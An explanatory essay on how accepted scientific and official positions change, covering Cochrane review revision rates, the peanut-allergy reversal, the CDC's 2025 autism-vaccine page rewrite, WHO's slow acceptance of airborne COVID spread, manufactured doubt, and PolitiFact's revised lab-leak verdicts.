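Formal assessments take years, and each grade describes only the evidence that the panel had. Experts may all agree that the evidence is poor, so a low GRADE rating does not mean that they disagree.

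### Kinds of change

"The science changed" can mean several things, and they call for different corrections.

| Change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open to settled | Evidence or proof ends the dispute | The Riemann hypothesis, which a computer-checked proof settled in November 2026 |
| Settled to open | Experts come to doubt an accepted answer and have no agreed replacement | Whether moderate drinking protects the heart |
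| Reversal | An incompatible answer replaces the accepted one | Bacteria, not excess acid, as the main cause of stomach ulcers |
| Narrower scope | The answer holds in fewer cases than people thought | Newton's equations, which fail near the speed of light |
| Stronger or weaker certainty | The answer stays and its grade moves | The human influence on warming between 2013 and 2021 |

*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* distinguishes replacement, in which a newer practice works better than the current one, from reversal, in which the current practice turns out to be useless or harmful. After a replacement, the old drug still works, so an assistant that recommends it is giving poor advice but is correct about the drug's effect.

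### How often reviews change their conclusions

The best records of how accepted answers change come from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the research on a medical question. Cochrane updates many of its reviews, so anyone can compare the old conclusion with the new.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) state in *Facts Fade Fast* that 20 to 30% of Cochrane reviews change their conclusions over time. They cite two papers, but this support is weaker than it looks. One, by Babić and colleagues, examined 40 reviews that Cochrane had closed or declared stable, and its abstract, as reproduced in *When is the evidence conclusive?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2022), gives no rate of change. The other, *Cochrane reviews in perspective* (Hughes, van Wely and Farquhar, 2012), is a three-page article in a journal of human reproduction, so a figure from it may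 not hold for the rest of medicine. Direct counts of how often conclusions change range more widely than 20 to 30%.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* | 204 reviews from 2010 with pooled results for the main outcome, updated by mid-2017 | 4% |
| *Investing in updating* | Reviews updated within a four-year period | 9% |
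| Vladika and colleagues | 1,535 questions that Cochrane reviewed at least twice between 2000 and early 2024 | 33% |

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Vladika and colleagues followed questions through up to nine reviews, so each answer had more chances to change. Their 1,535 questions went through 2,844 updates. If the 512 answers that changed each did so only once, about 18% of updates changed the verdict. The team also sorted every conclusion into "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and counted any move between these categories as a change.

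All 512 questions in the set changed verdict. Before the latest change, 237 had the verdict "not enough information", so these must have moved to a definite answer. Another 160 moved from a definite answer to "not enough information", and the remaining 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted".

So about 46% of the changes supplied an answer where there had been none, 31% withdrew one and 22% were reversals. Measured against all 1,535 questions, 7.5% ended in a reversal. This suggests that an old medical answer is more often incomplete than backwards. (Vladika and colleagues built the set to test whether language models repeat the superseded verdicts.)

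None of these rates applies to a medical claim picked at random. The same collection contains 12,122 questions that Cochrane reviewed only once. If none of their answers has changed, the share of answers that changed across the whole collection falls from 33% to 3.7%. The true share is probably in between, because some of those answers would have changed if anyone had reviewed the questions again.

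*Prioritising systematic reviews for updating* explains that Cochrane now asks authors to update reviews where there is a need, and considers updating firm conclusions redundant. Updated reviews therefore disproportionately cover doubtful questions, which pushes up the rate at which conclusions change. *Investing in updating* points out that the rate could also be too low if authors who know of contrary studies put off an update because it would be a lot of work.

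When Cochrane stops updating a review, the question it covers isn't necessarily settled. *Justifications for labelling Cochrane systematic reviews as stable were diverse* found that only 35 of 545 "stable" reviews had the label because the evidence was conclusive, while 86 had it because research in the area had stopped.

### How often trials overturn medical practice

In 2013 the physician Vinay Prasad and colleagues published a review of one leading medical journal's articles from 2001 to 2010, counting 146 practices that trials and other studies had contradicted. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives matching figures: 27% of the articles retested an established practice, and 40% of those found evidence for reversing it.

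Later counts were lower. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* identified 396 reversals in 3,017 randomised trials. Only 1,644 of those trials tested an established practice, so the comparable share is 24%. In cancer journals, the share was 13% (64 of 495), based on the numbers in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*.

The 40% figure describes practices that someone already doubted enough to test, so it doesn't mean that two-fifths of medicine is wrong, as people sometimes imply. Researchers rarely spend years and millions of dollars retesting a practice that nobody questions, and leading journals have reason to prefer surprising results. Not every reversal is final, either. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals, were inconclusive on 28%, and didn't exist for the rest.

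Doctors may also continue a practice after evidence contradicts it. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn that defenders of an entrenched practice may misinterpret or distort the evidence against it. An assistant that learns from what doctors do could adopt such a practice and overlook the trial that contradicted it.

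### A reversal from start to finish: peanuts for infants

In 1998 the UK Department of Health, concerned about rising peanut allergy, advised that infants from families with allergic conditions should avoid peanuts until age three (quoted in *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*). The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000. No trial had tested whether avoiding peanuts prevented the allergy, though it seemed reasonable that a child never exposed to peanuts could not become allergic to them.

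The Academy dropped its recommendation in 2008, and the UK withdrew its own in 2009 for lack of evidence that avoidance helped. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* reports that the 2010 US guidelines also found too little evidence to justify delaying allergenic foods beyond four to six months. These changes officially reopened a question that the evidence had never settled.

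By then researchers had noticed that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the UK as among Jewish children in Israel. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* explains that British families typically kept peanuts from young children, while Israeli families often gave them Bamba, a peanut snack, as one of their first solid foods. The two countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison could only suggest a cause.

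The LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), published in 2015, tested it. The researchers recruited infants aged 4 to 11 months who were at high risk of peanut allergy because they had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. They excluded 76 who reacted strongly to a skin-prick test with peanut extract, since these infants were probably already allergic, and randomly assigned the other 640 to eat or avoid peanuts. Those in the eating group had at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, about as much as in 24 grams of peanuts. The researchers tested the children for peanut allergy at age five by feeding them peanut.

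*Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* reports that 17.2% of high-risk infants who avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with 3.2% of those who ate them. The difference is 14 percentage points, so about seven infants (1 / 0.14) had to eat peanuts to prevent one allergy.

*Prevention of Food Allergy* reports the difference both in infants whose skin had not reacted at the start (13.7% against 1.9%) and in those with a slight reaction (35.3% against 10.6%). Because the families were assigned at random, other differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. The protection lasted after the children stopped eating peanuts for a year, and in 2024 the researchers reported that it was still there at about age 12.

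This was a full reversal for high-risk infants, because the accepted advice had raised the risk it was meant to lower. Professional bodies endorsed introducing peanuts early for this group in 2015, and a US expert panel issued detailed guidelines in January 2017. The guidelines recommended that infants with severe eczema or egg allergy start at four to six months, usually after an allergy test, and that those with milder eczema start at around six months. Other infants could start whenever their families introduced solid food.

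The evidence for infants at ordinary risk is weaker. *Defining the window of opportunity and target populations to prevent peanut allergy* describes the EAT trial, which recruited 1,303 breastfed infants from the general UK population and asked half of the families to introduce six allergenic foods early. Among all the infants, including those whose families didn't follow the diet, the reduction in food allergy was small enough to be due to chance. The reduction was clear only among families who kept to the demanding diet, and they may have differed from the others in ways that also affect allergy.

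Peanut allergy among US children rose from an estimated 0.4% in 1999 to about 2% in 2010. The old advice may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the rise, because officials issued it in response to an increase that had already begun. In 2025 Gabryszewski and colleagues used records from US paediatric practices to show that peanut allergy diagnoses in children under three had fallen by 27% after the 2015 guidance and by more than 40% after the 2017 guidelines. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in how doctors test. In Melbourne, where families also began to give peanuts much earlier, researchers tested one-year-olds directly and found a smaller fall, from 3.1% in 2007–11 to 2.6% in 2018–19, a difference that could be due to chance.

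## What should be inferred when an official body changes its position?

The peanut guidelines changed because a trial had produced new results, so parents could reasonably treat the new advice as evidence about peanuts. Official bodies also change their positions after an election, a lawsuit or the arrival of a new minister. Readers may learn a lot about the body from such a change but very little about the science, and on a web page it looks the same as a change prompted by new results.

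### The CDC's page on autism and vaccines

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, told parents that vaccines do not cause autism. The old version of its page *Autism and Vaccines*, dated 30 December 2024, gave as its key points that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, and that no vaccine ingredient had a known link either.

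On 19 November 2025 the CDC replaced the text of its page *Autism and Vaccines*. At the top of the new version, the agency said that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, because studies "have not ruled out" a link with the vaccines given to infants. It also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The agency kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk. In the footnote, it explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, had backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for health secretary after Kennedy promised to leave such statements up.

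The agency justified the change by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal bodies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. A spokesman for the health department, which oversees the CDC, said that the site now reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* (2025). He did not respond when reporters asked him for a specific study showing a link.

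That exchange comes from KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism*, which also covers how the change came about. Kennedy told *The New York Times* that he had ordered it himself. The head of a coalition of current and former health officials said nobody had asked the CDC's developmental disability group for its views. FactCheck.org, in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), adds that career staff reportedly did not know about the update or take part in it.

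Medical bodies rejected the new text within days. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. National autism and disability organisations called the new text false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). Children's Health Defense, the campaign group that Kennedy used to lead, welcomed the new text.

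The agency edited the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. But on 24 July the page still described the claim as not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*).

### The childhood vaccine schedule

In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11. Axios (2026) reported that officials announced the cut without new data, a month after President Trump demanded a review. For six diseases, including rotavirus and influenza, the CDC now advised parents to consult a doctor before vaccinating their children. Health Secretary Kennedy said that the new schedule, which resembles Denmark's, matched "international consensus".

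A vaccine schedule is a recommendation, so it depends on how common each disease is and how easily a sick child can see a doctor, as well as on the evidence about vaccines. Two countries can therefore recommend different vaccines from the same studies. Techdirt recounts that a Danish official made this point about the American plan, saying that Denmark has free universal healthcare and fewer serious outcomes from the infections it doesn't vaccinate against.

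The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. In March 2026 a federal judge halted the cut, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The judge also blocked Kennedy's appointments to the panel that normally advises on the schedule. Kennedy had fired the panel's 17 previous members in June 2025.

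Trump answered on 10 August with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. He publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. By then, Kennedy's own research programme had missed its deadline without producing evidence of a link, according to Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026).

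On 6 October an appeals court heard the government's challenge to the March ruling. The government's lawyer said the ruling was preventing the advisory panel from meeting (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order on appointments rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

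The case is about how the department made its decisions, so the March ruling isn't evidence that the old schedule was right, just as the January cut wasn't evidence that it was wrong. If the appeals court sides with the government, the official schedule may change again without any change in the studies.

### What "not ruled out" means

The CDC's central sentence, that studies have not ruled out the possibility that vaccines cause autism, is true because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. But a study can limit how large the effect could be, and a large study can bring that limit close to zero.

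In 2019 the Danish epidemiologist Anders Hviid and colleagues published a study of 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 received an autism diagnosis. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, they found that children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of children who had not, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02.

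A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, assuming chance is the only source of error. The data fit anything from a 15% lower risk among vaccinated children to a 2% higher one. About 1% of the children had a diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean about two extra cases per 10,000 children. That could explain almost none of the rise in diagnosed autism among American eight-year-olds, which went from about 1 in 150 in 2000 to 1 in 31 in 2022 by the CDC's own counts.

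The CDC objects that such studies miss vulnerable subgroups. Suppose the vaccine doubled the risk for a fraction f of children, who otherwise had an average risk, and did not affect the rest. The overall ratio would be 1 + f, so an upper limit of 1.02 means that f is at most 2%. The same limit also allows a stronger effect in a smaller group, such as a tenfold risk in about one child in 450. Hviid's team looked directly at some likely groups, such as children with an autistic sibling, and found no increase.

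The agency also objects that the studies are observational. This is a real limitation, because families who refuse a vaccine may differ from those who accept it, and the confidence interval covers only chance. But for a true 20% increase to show up as a ratio of 0.93, the difference would have to be large. The unvaccinated children would have needed a risk about 29% higher than the vaccinated children for reasons unrelated to the vaccine (1.20 / 0.93 = 1.29). A randomised trial would remove this worry, but researchers would have to leave some children unprotected against measles. The result would still be an interval, which no number of cases could reduce to zero width, and halving the width would take roughly four times as many cases.

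"Not ruled out" was already true in December 2024, when the CDC's page gave the opposite answer, and it will still be true after fifty more studies. It therefore can't explain why the agency changed its position in November 2025.

The CDC has a better argument about which vaccines researchers have studied. Most of the direct evidence concerns MMR, which American children first receive at about 12 months. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2012 that the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, which infants get before MMR. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 did not change that conclusion. "Vaccines do not cause autism" therefore combines claims that have different amounts of direct support.

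The gap is smaller than the CDC suggests, though, because researchers have also tested the ways infant vaccines might plausibly cause autism. FactCheck.org lists them: thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury; the number of proteins and sugars in the vaccines; and aluminium, which strengthens the immune response. Studies found no link between any of these and autism. The largest aluminium study, which Hviid and colleagues published in July 2025, covered more than 1.2 million Danish children. An agency worried about precision could have graded the claims for MMR and for each infant vaccine separately, but the CDC withdrew the whole sentence.

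It also used the aluminium study selectively, picking from the supplementary material a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. The study's secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of those would look significant even if aluminium had no effect.

### How far a change should move the odds

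Someone who can't read the studies still has to decide what to make of the new page. Bayes' rule, which Goldman used for experts who copy one another, works for agencies too:

new odds that the claim is true = old odds × P(body drops the claim, if true) / P(body drops the claim, if false)

Suppose a reader starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a claim, and an agency whose leader has long campaigned against the claim then withdraws it. The agency might withdraw the claim with probability 0.5 if it were false and 0.4 if it were true. An independent panel might also withdraw it with probability 0.5 if it were false, but with probability only 0.005 if it were true.

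| Who withdraws the claim | Probability if the claim is false | Probability if it is true | Odds afterwards | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency whose leader opposes the claim | 0.5 | 0.4 | about 79 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Independent panel | 0.5 | 0.005 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. They show that the same announcement can be almost no evidence against the old claim or nearly conclusive evidence, depending on how likely the body is to abandon a true claim.

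A reader who considers Kennedy's department as careful as an independent panel would use 0.005 and end up at even odds. That reader and a sceptic disagree about the department rather than about vaccines, and the evidence about the department favours a figure like 0.4 over one like 0.005. Kennedy ordered the change himself, reportedly without consulting the agency's specialists, and his spokesman named no study showing a link.

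The CDC's old page deserves the same scrutiny. The CDC now alleges that officials spread the earlier statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. If they would have written it whatever the studies found, it was weak evidence too. But that would not weaken the 2019 Danish study, which Danish researchers conducted with Danish funding. The odds also should not move much if a later administration simply restores the old wording.

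Changes at several agencies can also amount to one change. The EPA rewrote its page on the causes of climate change around the same time the CDC rewrote its page on autism. Both agencies answer to the same president, so a reader shouldn't count them as two independent bodies that each lost confidence in mainstream science.

The CDC's change justifies trusting the agency less, at least on subjects where Kennedy has taken a side. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and that some are writing their own. The change doesn't justify distrusting everything the agency publishes, because rewriting a page on autism doesn't alter the weekly count of measles cases.

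### When officials are slow: airborne COVID-19

Ignoring official changes altogether would be a mistake, and so would assuming that nothing has changed until officials announce it. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on Twitter, as a "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through touch and through droplets that soon fall to the ground. Earlier that month, one singer with symptoms had gone to a choir practice in Washington state, and 52 of the other 60 people there had fallen ill. Researchers found this hard to explain by droplets and touch alone.

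In July 2020 the aerosol scientist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, supported by 239 scientists. Three days later the WHO conceded that short-range airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms could not be "ruled out". It described airborne spread more plainly in April 2021 and began to use the word "airborne" that December.

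Part of the dispute was about vocabulary, since many infection-control specialists reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles that travel long distances through the air. The evidence in March 2020 was also thin, and experts in different disciplines interpreted it differently. The WHO erred by presenting an open question as a fact and then taking more than a year to correct itself clearly.

When the WHO wrote in July 2020 that airborne spread was not ruled out, no study had put a low limit on how much it contributed, so the WHO was describing a real gap in knowledge. The CDC used the same phrase about vaccines and autism in 2025, but by then the Danish cohort study had put a low limit on how much MMR could contribute.

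When an official body is slow to change its positions, the fact that it hasn't changed one is only weak evidence that the position is correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cautious organisation drops a false claim within a year with probability 0.3 and a true one with probability 0.01. If it keeps the claim for the year, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.7, or about 1.4. If it drops the claim, the odds fall by a factor of 30. Its corrections therefore deserve attention, but anyone who waits for them will often be late to recognise that a claim is false.

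### Tests that don't depend on who governs

Some features of an agency's change in position make it more or less likely that evidence caused the change. An outsider can check these features without knowing which party is in power, whereas nobody can look up the probability that an agency would abandon a true claim.

- **New evidence:** Does the body cite results that it lacked when it took the old position? If it does, readers can examine them. If it doesn't, something else probably prompted the change.
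- **Usual process:** Did the body's specialists, and any panel that normally reviews such decisions, take part? A leader who wants a particular answer finds it harder to get one when many people have to approve it.
- **Other countries:** Have bodies that answer to other governments reached the same conclusion? An election in one country doesn't put pressure on scientists in the rest.

The tests should work on politicians of any party, and a case from the Obama administration suggests that they do. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the Food and Drug Administration, which had concluded that girls of any age could safely buy a morning-after pill without a prescription. Sebelius said the data did not conclusively establish this for the youngest girls, an argument much like "not ruled out". In 2013 a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and scientifically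 unjustified.

| Decision | New evidence cited? | Usual process? | Agreement abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early peanuts for high-risk infants, 2015–17 | Yes, the LEAP trial | Yes | Yes |
| WHO accepts airborne spread of COVID-19, 2020–21 | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Age limit stays on the morning-after pill, 2011 | No | No | Mixed |
| CDC page on autism, 2025 | No study showing a link | No | No |
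| Cut in the US vaccine schedule, 2026 | No | No | Partly |

The autism reviews that the CDC lists date from 1991 to 2021, so officials already had them when they published the old page. The most recent study the CDC discusses is the Danish one on aluminium, whose main result counts against a link. Walker (2026) reports in *3 of RFK Jr.’s Favorite Anti-Vax Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized* that by June 2026 journals were retracting or re-examining three studies that Kennedy favours. The WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the evidence again after the CDC's change and reaffirmed in December 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism.

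The answer for the schedule is "partly" because Denmark does recommend fewer vaccines. But Danish officials never endorsed the claim that vaccines cause autism, and Danish researchers produced some of the best evidence against it. On its page, the CDC dismisses an earlier Danish study of MMR as possibly unreliable for Americans because Danish children follow a different schedule. Less than two months after posting that objection, the agency adopted a schedule that resembles Denmark's.

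An official body can be right to withdraw a claim before a trial has tested it, as when paediatricians withdrew their advice to avoid peanuts years before the LEAP trial's results. The CDC likewise presents its change on vaccines and autism as the withdrawal of an unsupported claim. A reader therefore also has to ask what the old claim rested on. The CDC's earlier claim that vaccines do not cause autism rested on dozens of studies that had looked for a link.

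Agreement among national agencies can mislead too. If twenty of them copied the WHO's early advice on droplets, the twenty-one bodies together count as one opinion. The usual review process can also protect a mistake when the reviewers are the people who first made the claim.

### Manufactured doubt

Some organisations try to make a settled question look open. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the method to the American tobacco industry. In December 1953, as evidence mounted that smoking caused cancer, the heads of the main cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they ran a statement in hundreds of newspapers that disputed that the link was proved and promised to fund research.

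The companies did not need to show that cigarettes were safe, because smokers had a reason to carry on and governments had a reason to wait as long as the public thought that scientists disagreed. An executive at one company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway then follow a few physicists with strong political views, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Seitz had directed a research programme for a tobacco company, and he and his allies went on to dispute the science of other environmental problems, including global warming.

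Asking for more research is normal in science, so the request alone proves nothing. It becomes suspicious when no result would satisfy the person making it. In the vaccine dispute, campaigners first suspected MMR, then thimerosal, and then aluminium and the number of vaccines. Each hypothesis was reasonable to test once, but each failure should have made the next one seem less likely, and campaigners treated each new hypothesis as if none had been tested before. The CDC says it will update its page after the health department's own investigation, but doesn't specify any result that would lead it to restore the old sentence. One autism researcher told Seitz and Armour that the investigation was the most closed project she had ever heard of, so outsiders can't check what would count as success.

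Doubt can spread among the public while the evidence stays the same. In 2016, 91% of Republicans said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks. By October 2025, 78% did, according to a Pew survey that Bloomberg Law cites. No study in those years had shown the vaccine to be more dangerous than researchers had thought.

A motive for spreading doubt does not make the doubt unfounded. A company may fund a sound study because it likes the result, and officials can misuse the charge of manufactured doubt to dismiss a question that is still open, such as where COVID-19 came from. The tobacco companies were wrong because studies kept finding more lung cancer among smokers, and they would have been just as wrong if they had sincerely believed cigarettes were safe.

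## How do fact-checkers handle verdicts that go out of date?

Fact-checkers are journalists who research public claims and publish a verdict on each, usually with a rating and a list of sources. Readers, search engines and AI assistants keep finding these verdicts for years, including some that turn out to be wrong or too confident. Several fact-checkers had this problem with the origin of COVID-19, which is still an open question. PolitiFact, an American site that belongs to the Poynter Institute, revised several of its articles on the subject on one day in May 2021. It kept the original texts, so anyone can compare how it handled each article.

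### Three claims under one name

People use "lab leak" for several claims. One is that a natural virus escaped in a research accident. The molecular biologist Alina Chan told Kim and Kertscher (*Debating the origins of the COVID-19 virus*, 2021) that this could be as simple as a researcher catching the virus in a remote area and carrying it to a city. Another is that scientists altered a virus before it escaped. A few people go further and say that someone released it on purpose.

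Evidence against one of these claims may not be evidence against the others. A genome with no signs of tampering is evidence against engineering, but it is also what we would expect if a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory freezer. PolitiFact made this distinction as early as April 2020. In a newsletter for Poynter (2020), it said it was "impossible" that scientists had created the virus, but also reported that the virus might have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began.

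### One claim, two treatments

On 15 September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that she had "solid scientific evidence" that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. She also said the Chinese government had released it intentionally. The next day Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, rated her claim "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's grade for claims it considers both false and ridiculous.

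Funke wrote that the virus's genetic structure "rules out" manipulation in a laboratory. He added that researchers might have been studying a natural virus that got out, and that the US Defense Intelligence Agency saw no credible evidence of a deliberate release. The article distinguished between manipulation, an accidental leak and a deliberate release. But readers who stopped at the summary learned only that health authorities said the virus "was not derived from a lab", which would also exclude an accidental leak.

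On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact removed the verdict from its database. It explained in an editor's note that it had relied partly on researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that their assertion was now "more widely disputed". It now considered Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". PolitiFact left the full article online with "Archived" in front of the headline.

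The same day, it added notes to two similar articles but kept their ratings. The articles were PolitiFact's *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (2020) and Kim's *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 ‘creation’* (2021).

| Who made the claim | Claim | Original rating | After 17 May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li-Meng Yan, September 2020 | The virus is man-made and came from a laboratory | Pants on Fire | No rating, text archived |
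| Natural News, an anti-vaccine website, February 2020 | Scientists engineered the virus in a laboratory | False | False, with a note |
| WorldNetDaily, a conservative news site, February 2021 | New evidence ties the creation of the virus to research that Anthony Fauci funded | False | False, with a note |

PolitiFact had a good reason to keep its rating of the WorldNetDaily claim. The claim was about particular experiments, so it could be false while the wider question was still open. Fauci's agency had helped pay for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Kim asked the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to read a paper from that work. Esvelt thought some of its techniques counted as gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that can make a pathogen more infectious or dangerous. But he said the work in the paper had definitely not led to the COVID-19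 virus, because the genetic sequences were different.

It is harder to defend treating the other two claims differently, because they are almost the same. PolitiFact described Natural News's version as "unsubstantiated", much as it described Yan's, yet Natural News's is still rated False and Yan's has no rating. Part of the problem is that PolitiFact's scale has no grade for "unproven". PolitiFact expects speakers to supply evidence for what they say, which is some reason to mark down a claim that has none. But "False" means that a claim is wrong, and PolitiFact was no longer willing to say that about Yan's. A program that searched both pages for PolitiFact's view on engineering would find two different answers with the same date.

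### A verdict stronger than its evidence

Funke argued that engineering was ruled out because any alteration would have left evidence in the genome and scientists had found none. The first premise is weak, since Kim and Kertscher reported that, according to some scientists, a very skilled team could alter a virus without leaving signs. The absence of traces would exclude engineering only if engineering always left them. If it left them half the time, finding none would halve the odds that the virus was engineered.

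A better argument against engineering is that the closest known relative of the COVID-19 virus in May 2021 seems to have been too different to be the starting point. That relative was RaTG13, a bat virus that the Wuhan institute had collected. The two were 96% similar, which leaves about 1,200 differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters. The virologist Robert Garry said that an engineer would have needed a starting virus at least 99% similar, and probably 99.9%. Nobody has shown that the institute had one. But the argument depends on which viruses the institute had, and China has not opened its records, so it doesn't rule out engineering either.

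PolitiFact's note mentioned no new discovery about the virus. Scientists had become more willing to voice doubts in public, and three days before the note, 18 prominent biologists had called in the journal *Science* for an investigation of both natural and laboratory origins. Whereas the advice to keep peanuts from infants failed because a trial contradicted it, Funke's verdict was too confident on the day he published it. Four months before he did, PolitiFact's editor, Holan (2020), had written in *Top 10 uncertainties about the coronavirus* that when fact-checkers correct false claims strongly, "sometimes the data limitations get lost in the discussion".

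The Washington Examiner's *PolitiFact retracts Wuhan lab theory ‘fact-check’* complains that the note never explains why PolitiFact believed its sources over others or what made it so certain. The complaint is fair, because readers of the note learn that the experts now disagree but not that the original inference was weak. However, the Examiner's headline treats PolitiFact's article as a verdict on the whole laboratory theory, although Funke had left open the possibility of an accident.

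Two months after PolitiFact's revisions, Snopes' *The ‘Occam’s Razor Argument’ Has Not Shifted in Favor of a Lab* (2021) argued that the revived laboratory theory rested on speculation and misread research. Even if Snopes was right, PolitiFact could still have been right to withdraw its rating, because the evidence for engineering can be weak but not weak enough to justify the phrase "rules out".

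FactCheck.org avoids some of these problems by not writing standard fact-checks on questions that divide reputable scientists. In *When the Science Is Messy*, it explains that it instead writes a background article or a set of questions and answers, covering the data and why experts read them differently. Its coverage of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump promoted for COVID-19, followed the evidence. It first reported that there was little sign the drug worked and that larger trials were needed, and it became firmer as good trials found no benefit. With this approach, a false claim may go without a clear answer while scientists argue, but a fact-checker can still rate what the speaker says about the evidence. Yan's claim to have solid proof was open to challenge in 2020, whatever the origin of the virus.

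### How Facebook multiplied the verdicts

Facebook paid fact-checkers, including PolitiFact, to rate posts. When they rated a post false, software found duplicates and put warning labels on those too, according to the company's head of integrity, Rosen (2020), in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*. In March 2020, about 4,000 articles by fact-checkers led to warnings on about 40 million posts, or roughly 10,000 per article. When people saw a label, 95% of the time they did not go on to view the post. Facebook labelled the clip of Yan's interview as false information.

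On 8 February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". Its list of banned claims also included the claim that vaccines cause autism, which had far more evidence against it. Facebook lifted the ban on the man-made claim on 26 May, after 107 days, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. Earlier that day, President Biden had ordered US intelligence agencies to report on the virus's origin within 90 days. Facebook did not say that the virus was now more likely to have been engineered.

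A mistake is harder to correct after a platform removes a post than after a fact-checker removes a verdict. PolitiFact's readers can still read Funke's article beside the note, but Facebook's users could not look up what the company had taken down. Facebook kept a better record of its own rules. Rosen added each change, with its date, to the top of the same page and left the earlier entries in place, so anyone can find out what the policy was in March 2021.

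People also lost the distinction between the claims when they retold the story. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) describes a ban on posts suggesting that COVID-19 emerged from a laboratory. Facebook's published wording did not mention accidents with a natural virus, though moderators may have applied the rule more broadly.

### Where the question stands

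In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, a panel of 27 independent experts, reported that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus that causes COVID-19 spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO, 2025). China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety at the city's laboratories. The WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration. Twenty-three of the group's original members repeat in *COVID’s origins*, published in Nature, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

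The evidence that the virus spread to humans from animals is circumstantial but varied. FactCheck.org's *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025) reports that the earliest known cases cluster around a Wuhan market, including those with no known link to it. Researchers found traces of the virus in the part of the market that held animals able to carry such viruses. A 2022 analysis of early genomes concluded that the virus had probably jumped to humans at least twice, which a single laboratory accident would not easily explain.

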